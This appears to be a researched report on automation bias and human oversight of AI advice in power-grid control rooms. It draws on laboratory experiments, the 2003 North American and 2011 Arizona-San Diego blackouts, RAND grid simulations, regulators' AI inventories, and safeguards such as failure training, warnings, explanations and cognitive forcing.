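A second experiment tested the idea on 88 other engineering students, who all used the aid that carried out repairs. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been.

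Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped at least one necessary check, and five had made all the necessary checks. Four of these five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but their screens had shown a much lower reading. Only one of the 11 followed the aid despite knowing that the readings contradicted it, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling the readings.

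The numbers are small, and a person can notice something and forget it moments later. Still, the click records, the timing and the students' answers all fit the same explanation, which resembles what happened to the pilots who remembered cues that never appeared. People tend to see the reading they expect, and the aid's advice has just created that expectation.

This is a problem for any company that wants to prove its oversight works. A log might record that the control-room operator opened the EMS, compared the solar readings and then accepted the AI's proposal. But an operator who clicked through the readings without understanding them could leave the same log. The company would learn more from whether the operator slowed down when the readings conflicted with the proposal.

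The second experiment also had a lower error rate. The critical error was the aid's first for 44 of the students, and nine of them (20%) followed it. The other 44 had already seen the aid fail once, and only two of them followed the critical error.

### Does more automation mean worse failures?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But it made performance worse when the automation failed, and reduced people's *situation awareness*, meaning their grasp of what the system was doing. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

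The researchers divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. Within each experiment they ranked the systems from least to most automated, and then measured how well that order matched the order of the results with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, the formula is:

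τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose people score 70 without automation, 85 with a little and 80 with a lot. More automation goes with a better score in two of the three pairwise comparisons and a worse score in one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. τ ranges from −1, when every increase in automation makes the result worse, to 1, when every increase improves it.

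The average tau was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance when people had to take over after the automation failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The benefit was therefore more consistent than the harm. Tau uses only the order of the results, so these averages don't show how severe the harm was. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, which in a control room is roughly the step from sorting alarms to proposing a switching order.

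The evidence that more automation makes people perform worse is weaker when the aid gives wrong advice than when it breaks down. The first AutoCAMS experiment tested both situations. When the students lost their aid and had to work by hand again, those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse than before at keeping oxygen within limits, while the others had improved with practice. But the three groups were about equally likely to accept the aid's wrong diagnosis.

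In one AutoCAMS study, people with a more automated aid spent longer checking it. Manzey and colleagues report that Lorenz and colleagues gave some people an aid that acted by itself after a fixed delay unless they vetoed it. These people spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions. They may have used the delay to check because approving quickly would have saved them no time. But the two groups were under different time pressure and improved with practice, so it is hard to be sure what caused the difference.

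Whether the trade-off is worth making depends on how often the aid fails and what each failure costs. The flight experiment provides enough figures for a rough calculation. The aid added about 0.127 correct responses per event when it was right, and cost about 0.516 per event when it was wrong. If it fails on a share p of events, it breaks even when:

0.127 × (1 − p) = 0.516 × p

This gives p ≈ 0.20, so the aid would be worth having if it failed on fewer than a fifth of events. But if a mistake on a failed event did ten times as much harm as a routine mistake, the break-even failure rate would fall to about 2.4%. The calculation assumes that people would rely on the aid equally whatever its failure rate. If a forecasting tool saves a little money every day but misleads operators once a year, whether it is worth buying depends almost entirely on what happens on that one day.

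### Did nuclear operators show the same trade-off?

Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that most participants in the 18 experiments were not professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the trade-off on licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which simulates an entire plant.

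The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with three versions of a computerised procedure system, each more automated than the last. The researchers then made a valve fail to close. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the researchers found no effect of automation on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. If the trade-off applied, the crews with the most automation should have understood the plant least and handled the failure worst.

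The slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describe other nuclear simulator studies with similar findings. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the decline they had expected was absent.

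In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how people handled failures. This study deserves less weight because its participants worked alone and were free to ignore the procedure system, and because the slides describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 study was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the valve failed but the automation did not. The procedure system kept working correctly, so there is no reason to expect that more help from it would hurt. This objection is decisive for the question of over-trust because the crews never received wrong advice.

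The test was still useful because failures in a real plant or grid are often in a valve, a line or a sensor, while the software works as designed. Crews with highly automated procedures dealt with the broken valve as well as crews working by hand, which is mildly reassuring.

The study's measure of situation awareness is a weaker point. Operators answered a questionnaire about which plant readings were important. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the questionnaire by saying that it had worked well in another experiment and that its results changed with the scenario. This shows that the questionnaire measures something real, but not that it measures awareness of the plant's current state.

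The study was also small, with eight crews in each condition. If automation doubled the number of crews that mishandled the fault from two to four, that would be a serious effect in a nuclear plant, but chance could easily produce the same difference. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown the benefit side of the trade-off.

Contrary to the main result, the crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning mark this in their slides as support for the trade-off, but Wickens and colleagues think the researchers gave it too little weight. People are not always good judges of their own performance, but experienced crews may notice a difficulty before it causes errors.

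Wickens and colleagues make the stronger argument about this particular study, but Jamieson and Skraaning have a fair case on the wider question. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks are a poor guide to performance in complex ones. Their slides also cite an experiment with air traffic controllers in which more automation had no measurable effect. Wickens and colleagues themselves describe the question as open for complex, real workplaces.

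The dispute settles less than it seems to for a company considering a switching recommender. The nuclear studies cast doubt on the claim that more automation always leaves experts less able to cope, but they don't show that experts reject wrong advice. The pilots who followed wrong advice about ice are evidence that experts often accept it.

### Good advice that people ignore, and newer AI

People can also rely on automation too little. When the flight aid was right, the students still failed to respond correctly to about five events in 88, though some of those failures were probably slips by busy people.

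Trust also falls faster than it grows. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, students who saw the aid fail at the start of the session rated it as much less trustworthy, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Throughout the session, they made 97% of the necessary checks, compared with 92% for the other students. Their lower trust was healthy because they checked more but kept using the aid.

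The outcome is worse when people stop using a good tool altogether, as Swissgrid's control room largely did with its Optimizer before the company automated the task. Laboratory experiments can easily miss this under-use because participants, unlike an operator with 20 years' experience, usually have no other work to do and no established way of working to go back to.

None of the AutoCAMS or flight experiments used a language model, and their aids named a fault or an instruction without giving reasons. A language model can write a fluent explanation of why a busbar coupler should open, which might make a wrong proposal more convincing. It can also list the readings it relied on, which would make a proposal quicker to check. The older experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

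These experiments are still relevant because the main weakness they found was in people's attention, not in a particular kind of software. Someone who reads the nitrogen flow as normal because a simple aid indicated that it was could do the same after reading three persuasive paragraphs from an AI model. A more accurate model would give wrong advice less often, but operators would then have fewer chances to learn to recognize it.

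### What carries over to an operator on shift?

The aids in these experiments failed far more often than a good control-room tool would. The flight aid failed 12 times in just over an hour, and the first AutoCAMS aid failed once in 19 faults. If a control-room tool makes five proposals per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, an operator will see a wrong one about every 200 shifts. Manzey and colleagues expected long runs of good advice to make people check less, because skipping a check saves effort and nothing bad happens.

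The results don't clearly support the idea that a longer run of correct advice makes people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Students whose aid had been right 20 times in a row were no more likely to accept its first wrong diagnosis than students whose aid had been right five times. But the 20 correct diagnoses came in a single afternoon, and the researchers caution that such effects develop over months or years in real work. On the other hand, most laboratory failures come without warning, while an operator may learn that a solar forecast is unreliable on foggy mornings and check it more carefully then.

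Control-room operators ought to be more careful than the AutoCAMS students, who received €70 and risked nothing, because an operator's mistake could black out a city. But making the pilots formally accountable changed little, which suggests that outside pressure is not enough. Higher stakes could also push an operator towards the AI's advice, if a wrong refusal would be harder to defend than a wrong acceptance.

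Control-room operators rarely work alone, but a second person may not catch what the first one misses. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In the published study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

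The second student in each pair couldn't give the task their full attention, because the researchers had also given them 75 multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. This is fairly realistic, since a shift supervisor in a storm has other work too. But the students had little training on the task, whereas a control-room team may have worked together for years. The experiment shows that adding a person doesn't automatically add a check. A colleague who looks at the same screen and has read the same recommendation is likely to expect the same thing.

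*Training and knowledge.* A certified operator knows the grid far better than a student knows a space capsule after half a day. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, which reanalyses three studies from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supports using students in some research. Students doing simplified tasks and experts doing realistic ones faced similar mental demands. But the studies measured workload, so they don't show whether the two groups would be equally likely to follow wrong advice.

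Greater knowledge should help most when a wrong proposal is also unusual, such as opening a coupler that nobody opens on a weekday. It may help less when the proposal looks ordinary and is wrong only because of one stale reading. The students in the AutoCAMS experiment who accepted the wrong diagnosis had the same training as the 13 unaided students who found the right one, and most of those who accepted it had the decisive reading open on the screen.

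## What has been observed among grid operators and in real blackouts?

There is very little direct evidence on how control-room operators respond to AI advice. In a 2022 trial at a US national laboratory, the only participant trusted an AI tool too little and often avoided it. The clearest case of over-trust is the North American blackout of August 2003, when operators relied for more than an hour on alarm software that had stopped working. That software was conventional and gave no advice, so the case is more relevant to AI that misses a problem than to AI that recommends the wrong action.

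### One participant, seven problems

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested an early AI tool called ACAT in a replica control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. ACAT recommends ways to fix problems that contingency analysis finds. It looks for steps that would move the grid from its current state to a known stable one, and a neural network checks whether those steps would cause new problems. The recommendation appears as text on a large monitor.

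The participant worked through seven problems on a simulated grid of 118 substations. Typically a line or transformer had failed, and the participant had to prevent overloads or a voltage collapse elsewhere. The participant attempted each problem with and without ACAT, had the written procedures available throughout, and was free to ignore the AI's advice.

After each trial, the participant rated either ACAT or the written procedures from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reliability and technical competence. In five of the seven problems, ACAT scored lower than the procedures on every quality. Its averages for those problems ranged from 1.73 to 2.29, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures.

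The participant had good reasons for the low scores. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, but operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation before using it. ACAT also recommended disconnecting customers too often and didn't suggest common remedies such as switching lines or starting idle power plants. The participant solved all seven problems without disconnecting anyone, so it was sensible to override the advice to disconnect customers.

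In some problems, though, ACAT seems to have helped a participant who still distrusted it. Wenskovitch and colleagues gave better (lower) scores to solutions that changed the grid less, because moving generation costs money and switching equipment carries some risk. In a problem that began with a failed transformer, the participant scored 369 on the first attempt without ACAT and 182 with it. A repeat without ACAT scored 285, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The participant took almost twice as long with ACAT as on the first attempt, partly because of extra checks on its recommendation, and still trusted it less than the procedures.

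The participant took longer with ACAT in four of the seven problems. In three of those four, the ACAT trial came first, when the problem was new, so the comparison is slightly biased against ACAT. A chest strap also measured the participant's heart rate variability, which falls as mental workload rises. This measure indicated a higher workload with ACAT in about half of the problems, although the participant's own workload ratings hardly differed.

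People can also make mistakes when they depart from a plan that works. In one ACAT trial, the participant found a complete solution in a test copy of the grid, then left out a step when applying it to the simulated live grid. The participant was confident that the other steps would be enough, but some violations of the grid's limits remained.

In the hardest problem, which was also the most relevant to an emergency, the ordinary contingency analysis failed to produce a solution. The participant had only the written procedures and, in one of the two trials, the AI tool ACAT. The participant resolved the problem with ACAT available, but still rated the procedures much higher than ACAT.

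The trial can't show how often operators accept wrong AI advice, because Wenskovitch and colleagues planted no errors and had only one participant. If a fifth of operators would accept a particular wrong proposal, which is near the low end of the laboratory results, a test with one operator would have an 80% chance of finding no problem. The researchers would need 14 operators to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accept it.

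The participant also reported having too little experience with ACAT to know how reliable it was. That is a good reason to be cautious with a new tool, but an operator who has seen a tool give good advice for a year may behave quite differently. Today's tools are also much better than ACAT, an early prototype, so operators will have fewer obvious reasons to distrust them.

### Would operators know a bad answer when they saw one?

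In the survey in NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, 53% of industry respondents agreed that they would know when an AI tool was giving a bad answer, and 47% disagreed.

If all 47 respondents answered the question, 25 agreed and 22 disagreed. The percentages would be the same if only 17 people had answered and split nine to eight. Even with 47 answers from a random sample, the share of the industry that agrees could plausibly be from 39% to 67%. The sample was not random, since people chose whether to respond, and those with a strong interest in AI were probably more likely to do so.

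The answers also measure confidence, which may have little to do with ability. Someone who expects to miss bad answers has a reason to check the EMS before accepting a proposal, so the 47% might be the better overseers. A more useful question would have been when an AI tool last gave respondents a bad answer and how they found out.

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) at RTE, the French grid company, describe control-room operators who mostly search for remedies by hand, using experience, and then test them in a simulator. Operators can take months to learn to run an unfamiliar part of the grid. The researchers feared that persuasive recommendations would lead operators to rely on an assistant and gradually lose this knowledge, "with potentially catastrophic consequences when it fails".

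Marot and colleagues base the design of their assistant on a common psychological model in which people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. Experts can handle most situations by intuition, and slow down when something looks unusual. The researchers want the assistant to strengthen operators' intuition while operators keep control of the deliberate thinking. They also recommend regular training and manual problem-solving.

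Nothing prompts an expert to slow down when a wrong recommendation looks ordinary. RTE's researchers recognised that experts can be overconfident and overlook unusual information. But their paper describes a design, so it is evidence of what a grid company feared in 2020, not of how its operators behave.

AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, could provide better evidence. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. The project would be most useful here if researchers deliberately gave operators some wrong recommendations and tested enough operators to estimate how many accepted them.

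### August 2003: no alarms, so no problem

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The two governments set up the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. The Midwest ISO (MISO) was the reliability coordinator, so its staff were supposed to notice problems that FirstEnergy missed.

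| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A large FirstEnergy generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells computer staff that something is seriously wrong with the system |
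| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is running normally again |
| 16:06 | A fourth line disconnects and the blackout starts to spread |

A line in Indiana was out of service, but MISO's model still treated it as connected. The measurements therefore did not fit the model, and the state estimator could not find a good solution. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, which normally took place every five minutes, and corrected the model, but then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed outside MISO's area. The model had the wrong status for that line too, so the estimator failed again. As a result, MISO had no effective contingency analysis for most of the afternoon.

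FirstEnergy's failure was harder to notice. Its alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new alarms queued behind it without reaching the screens. The server that ran the program failed at 14:41. A backup server took over, inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. An automatic message alerted the computer staff, who restarted the main server and believed they had fixed it. They did not ask the control-room operators whether the alarms were working, and the operators did not know the alarms had failed.

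Measurements still reached the operators' screens, though more slowly, and an operator who looked for the failed lines could have found them. But operators normally relied on alarms to know where to look, and a lack of alarms looks much like normal operation.

### How did operators treat the phone calls?

Callers told FirstEnergy's operators that something was wrong. At 14:32, staff at American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company, called about a line between the two companies that had briefly disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm for it. AEP called again at 15:19, after confirming from equipment at the site that the line had disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator again replied that there had been no alarms and therefore no problem. More calls followed after 15:30, including from MISO and FirstEnergy's own Perry nuclear plant, whose staff reported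 voltage swings.

This is an omission error by professionals, who gave the lack of alarms more weight than a neighbour's report of what the equipment had done.

Dismissing the first call was reasonable. Suppose an operator starts the day believing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarm system has failed, and that a call reporting trouble the alarms have missed is 20 times as likely if they have failed as if they are working. After one such call, the chance of failure is still only about 2%. After two independent calls it is 29%, and after three it is 89%. These figures are invented, but they show how an operator who judges each call separately can make a reasonable decision every time and still miss the overall pattern.

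FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour between the first line failure and the start of the cascade, unlike those in Spain in 2025, who had seconds. The task force concluded that disconnecting customers using about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the blackout from spreading. The operators did not realise that they needed to act. The company had its own contingency analysis, which staff usually ran by hand because the automatic version had given trouble for years, but nobody consulted it that afternoon.

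### What does 2003 show about AI?

An AI alarm tool could hide line failures without crashing, by ranking them last. The computer staff would get no automatic message, and NERC's later rule on alarm failures would probably not apply. Operators would see a screen full of other alarms, so they would have even less reason to suspect their alarm system than FirstEnergy's operators had.

The phone calls are more encouraging. AEP's staff could see what FirstEnergy could not because they had their own measurements and did not use FirstEnergy's alarm software. If neighbouring companies all bought the same AI tool with the same blind spot, such a call would be less likely. A second control room also isn't enough by itself. MISO's tool failed for reasons unrelated to FirstEnergy's failure, but the two failures overlapped for nearly two hours.

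The blackout provides no evidence about commission errors, because FirstEnergy's software made no recommendations. Over-trust was also just one of several causes. The first three lines were carrying less than their rated load when they touched trees, so better tree trimming might have prevented the blackout. The task force also criticised FirstEnergy's understanding of its own grid and MISO's ability to support it.

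### September 2011: a correct warning that nobody was watching

Operators can also fail to use a tool whose output is correct. On 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona disconnected, and San Diego lost power 11 minutes later. The outage affected about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico. FERC and NERC jointly investigated it and published *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* in 2012.

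One of the companies involved was the Imperial Irrigation District, which supplies electricity in the desert east of San Diego. It had two large transformers at a substation in the Coachella Valley. About 44 minutes before the Arizona line failed, the company's contingency analysis showed that if one transformer disconnected, the other would overload so badly that its protection would disconnect it too. The operator was not actively monitoring the results and took no action. When the Arizona line failed, power rerouted through the district's grid, and both transformers disconnected in less than a minute.

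The contingency analysis had correctly shown that the transformers had too little margin, although it had not predicted the actual event, which began with a line in another company's area. An operator who had seen the result would have had 44 minutes to start local generation and reduce the flow through the transformers.

A more accurate AI tool would not have helped if its results had appeared on the same unwatched screen. The problem in 2003 was different, and the obvious remedy for each could worsen the other. If the district had made every contingency result sound an alarm, its operators would have been less likely to miss this one, but they would also have had more reason to assume, as FirstEnergy's operators did, that no alarm meant no problem.

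The two cases show that experienced staff can rely on a tool that has failed and overlook one that is working. Neither investigation can show how common these errors are or which happens more often. Investigators study days that ended in a blackout, and seldom hear about days when an operator noticed that the alarms had stopped and phoned a neighbouring grid operator.

### What if many companies on one grid use AI?

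RAND, a US research organisation, has simulated the effects of AI spreading across a grid. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) found that performance could become less stable as more "operators" gained AI. These "operators" are power generators and load aggregators, which arrange supply for groups of consumers. None represents a person in a control room, so "players" is a better name.

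In the simulation, one randomly chosen player at a time decides how much power to produce or consume. Generators have costs, aggregators benefit from consumption, and everyone loses if supply and demand do not match. Players usually choose the option with the best payoff, but not always. The rule is:

probability of choosing action a = exp(T × u(a)) ÷ sum of exp(T × u(b)) over every action b the player considers

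Here u is the payoff from an action, and T sets how consistently players pick the best one. If T × u is 0 for a good action and −5 for a bad one, a player choosing between them would pick the bad one about seven times in 1,000.

Tapia and colleagues tested four improvements AI might add: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to choose the best action. They tested each one separately, with one to twelve AI players, and ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 turns.

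Only the wider choice of actions caused trouble. In that version, AI players considered every possible action, while the others considered only small changes from what they were already doing. With three AI players of each type, the simulated grid reached its best outcome fairly quickly and stayed there. With more AI players it got there faster, but a growing number of runs later slipped to a much worse outcome. (At one point the paper gives six of each type for the stable case, so the exact tipping point is uncertain.)

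Suppose ordinary players can change their output by at most 10 megawatts per turn, and an AI player mistakenly raises its output by 100. Ten ordinary players would each have to cut 10 megawatts, one at a time, to cancel the mistake, and another AI player might make a second large mistake before they finish. An ordinary player's mistake is never larger than 10 megawatts, so the next player can usually correct it.

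| Simulation | Overall welfare (best possible is about 0) |
|---|---|
| A few AI players with a full choice of actions | About −15,000 |
| All players limited to small changes | About −970,000 |
| Runs that slipped to the worse outcome | About −4,500,000 |

Limiting everyone to small changes prevented the worst outcome, but the grid settled well short of the best one. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a somewhat wider limit might do better.

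### Do the simulations support human oversight?

Tapia and colleagues recommend either human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure or restricting AI to less critical roles. Their model doesn't test oversight, because no player reviews, approves or rejects another's decision. The players without AI steadied the grid only because they could not make large changes in the model. An AI tool with the same limit would also have steadied the grid, and a person who could approve large changes might not have.

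The result therefore supports limits on the size of automated actions, such as letting a tool adjust a chlorine dose by no more than 5% without approval. But it depends heavily on the assumption that operators don't make large changes. Real operators do, for example when they disconnect 200 megawatts of customers, and a real AI tool would normally test a large change before recommending it.

RAND's summary for general readers is less precise than the working paper. It describes companies without AI as struggling to understand the unexpected moves of companies with it, but players in the model do not try to interpret anyone's moves, and those without AI helped keep the grid stable. The summary also omits that three of the four AI capabilities caused no such decline.

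The model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, so it cannot show whether AI makes blackouts more likely. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they started from, and they present their findings as a reason for more research. The simulations are useful mainly as a warning that a successful trial at two or three companies may not predict what happens when 20 companies use similar tools.

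### Regulators are starting to ask

RAND also recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI. New York's Public Service Commission has started to do this with the inventory it ordered in September 2026. Utilities must report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and the first reports were due around mid-November.

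In its order, the commission explains its concerns, which include fabricated answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", meaning that a system may work well until conditions change. The order does not present findings about how utilities or their operators have performed, although Utility Dive's headline uses the word "audit".

The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. So a demand forecast and a switching recommender would both have to appear in the inventory. But the European Commission's draft guidelines leave demand forecasting outside the EU's high-risk rules, and may leave out switching recommenders too.

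The uses of AI that New York regulators and utilities have described so far are mostly outside the control room. They include predicting outages, inspecting equipment, analysing drone images of trees near power lines and finding spare capacity for large new customers. But the regulators acknowledge that the extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear", which is why they want the inventory.

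Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it would use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously. Its chief financial officer said accountability and risk management would stay with people. The company declined to tell Utility Dive which processes it planned to automate, so outsiders cannot judge what those people could stop.

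In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). That review might address this more directly, since it would collect details of each AI system, including the level of human oversight.

A company could truthfully answer that question by reporting that a certified operator reviews every recommendation. FirstEnergy could have given a similar answer about its alarms in 2003. Regulators would learn more by also asking what share of the wrong recommendations operators rejected, and how the company found out about the ones they missed.

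## Which safeguards reduce over-trust, and does requiring human approval help?

The best-supported safeguard against over-trust is to let people practise with an automated aid that sometimes fails. Making people think before they see the advice helps in some experiments but not in others. Explanations often make people follow the AI more, whether or not it is right. Requiring human approval can prevent serious harm, but when a tool is usually right, operators may reject more good recommendations than bad ones.

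Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. No published study seems to have tested any of these safeguards on experienced control-room operators using AI advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) comes close in its setting, a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, where 23 of the 92 participants had an AI decision-support system. But the participants were 25 years old on average, and only some of them knew anything about control-room work.

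### Practice with an aid that fails

The 24 engineering students in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* used AutoCAMS, the space-capsule simulation. Bahner and colleagues warned all of them that the automated aid could fail. For half the students, it also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training.

In the test that followed, the aid again left a fault unannounced. 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When another fault went unannounced later in the session, only 22% of the warned students missed it. By then they had also seen the aid fail, and that one experience seems to have helped them about as much as the training helped the others.

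The practice didn't reduce commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, about three-quarters of the students in each group followed it. The practice had taught students that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could misidentify one. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the readings more often when no alarm was showing.

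A grid company would therefore need at least two kinds of exercise, one in which a line fails but the alarm software stays silent, and another in which an AI co-pilot recommends opening the wrong busbar coupler. Many companies already have to train operators on simulators, so the extra cost should be small.

It is unclear how long the benefit of an early failure lasts. In the AutoCAMS experiment with 88 students, an early failure cut the share who followed a later wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that none of the 22 students who had seen five correct diagnoses since the early failure followed the wrong one, but two of the 22 who had seen 20 did. The difference could easily be chance, but it would also fit a benefit that slowly fades, which would matter because an operator may go months between failures.

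### Warnings about AI error

The AI Act's provision on automation bias will probably lead vendors to rely on warnings, which are cheap. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic about training, which reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The results support the conclusion about instructions, since every student received a warning and many still followed the aid.

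*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 paper, reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples from fictitious patients with help from a biased AI. Those who received warnings picked up less of its bias. One experiment tested whether the framing of the information mattered, for example by emphasising the percentage of answers the AI got wrong. A control-room equivalent would be to tell operators that a solar forecast misses by more than 10% on one foggy morning in four. Unlike a general statement that AI can make mistakes, that gives them a reason to check the forecast on foggy mornings.

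### Explanations and displayed confidence

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Explanations made participants more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. Their decisions still became more accurate overall, probably because the AI was right 75% of the time.

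Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI more, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right. When the conclusions disagreed, people's decisions didn't change. In a real tool, agreement often would be a sign of accuracy, but a co-pilot could mislead operators in the same way if it reported that two of its models agreed when both had used the same frozen meter.

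Explanations can help if they make the advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task without it. When people answered questions with an AI in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. These findings favour explaining a switching proposal with a short list of the lines that would change most, their current loadings and the time of each reading. An operator can check that list against the EMS in seconds, but could not check three paragraphs of reasoning that quickly.

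A tool can also display how confident it is. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research in which displaying confidence improved diagnoses, but notes that neural networks are often poorly *calibrated*, meaning their stated confidence does not match how often they are right. A company can test this from its records. If a tool made 200 proposals with 95% confidence, about 10 should have been wrong. If 30 were wrong, the tool was right only 85% of the time, and the display was encouraging operators to trust it too much. The company should also check storms and heatwaves separately, because a tool that is well calibrated over a year can still be badly overconfident on the few days that matter most.

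### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think before they can accept a recommendation, for instance by delaying the AI's answer or asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared this with ordinary explanations. Participants picked the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrate and then chose the best replacement for it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
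|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient picked when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points when people chose the ingredient, but only from 30% to 26% on the full decision, a difference that could be chance. In cases where the AI was wrong, people working without it still did much better than both groups that had it.

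Forcing improved decisions when the AI was wrong but left overall performance about the same as with explanations, so people may have made slightly worse decisions when the AI was right. The benefit also varied between people. Forcing cut acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy demanding thinking. The drop among the others, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant.

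The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, but it may not work for every task. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and none of three forms of cognitive forcing reduced bias from the AI's recommendations.

In a control room, having operators decide before they see the AI's recommendation would suit planning better than emergencies. An operator planning tomorrow's switching could write down a preferred layout before opening the tool's list, but one with 15 minutes to remove an overload doesn't have time to solve the problem twice. At the very least, rejecting a proposal should be as easy as accepting it. A screen that takes one click to accept but requires a written reason to reject encourages over-trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)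 describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

### A second person or a second calculation

Adding a second person can make each person less careful. In the *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) experiments, people who shared the job of checking an automated system made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of its failures. As a result, pairs did no better than individuals.

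The loss of effort probably doesn't explain the whole result. Suppose a person working alone finds 60% of failures. Each member of a pair would then find 45%, and together they would find about 70% (1 − 0.55²) if their misses were independent. Real pairs did no better than one person, so the partners seem to have missed many of the same failures.

In an earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, merely telling people that a crewmate was also monitoring made them check less and miss more failures. In both studies, people who expected feedback on their own performance checked more, and in the 2018 study pairs then outperformed individuals. A company that relies on a shift supervisor to confirm AI proposals should therefore record and discuss what each person checked as well as what the pair decided.

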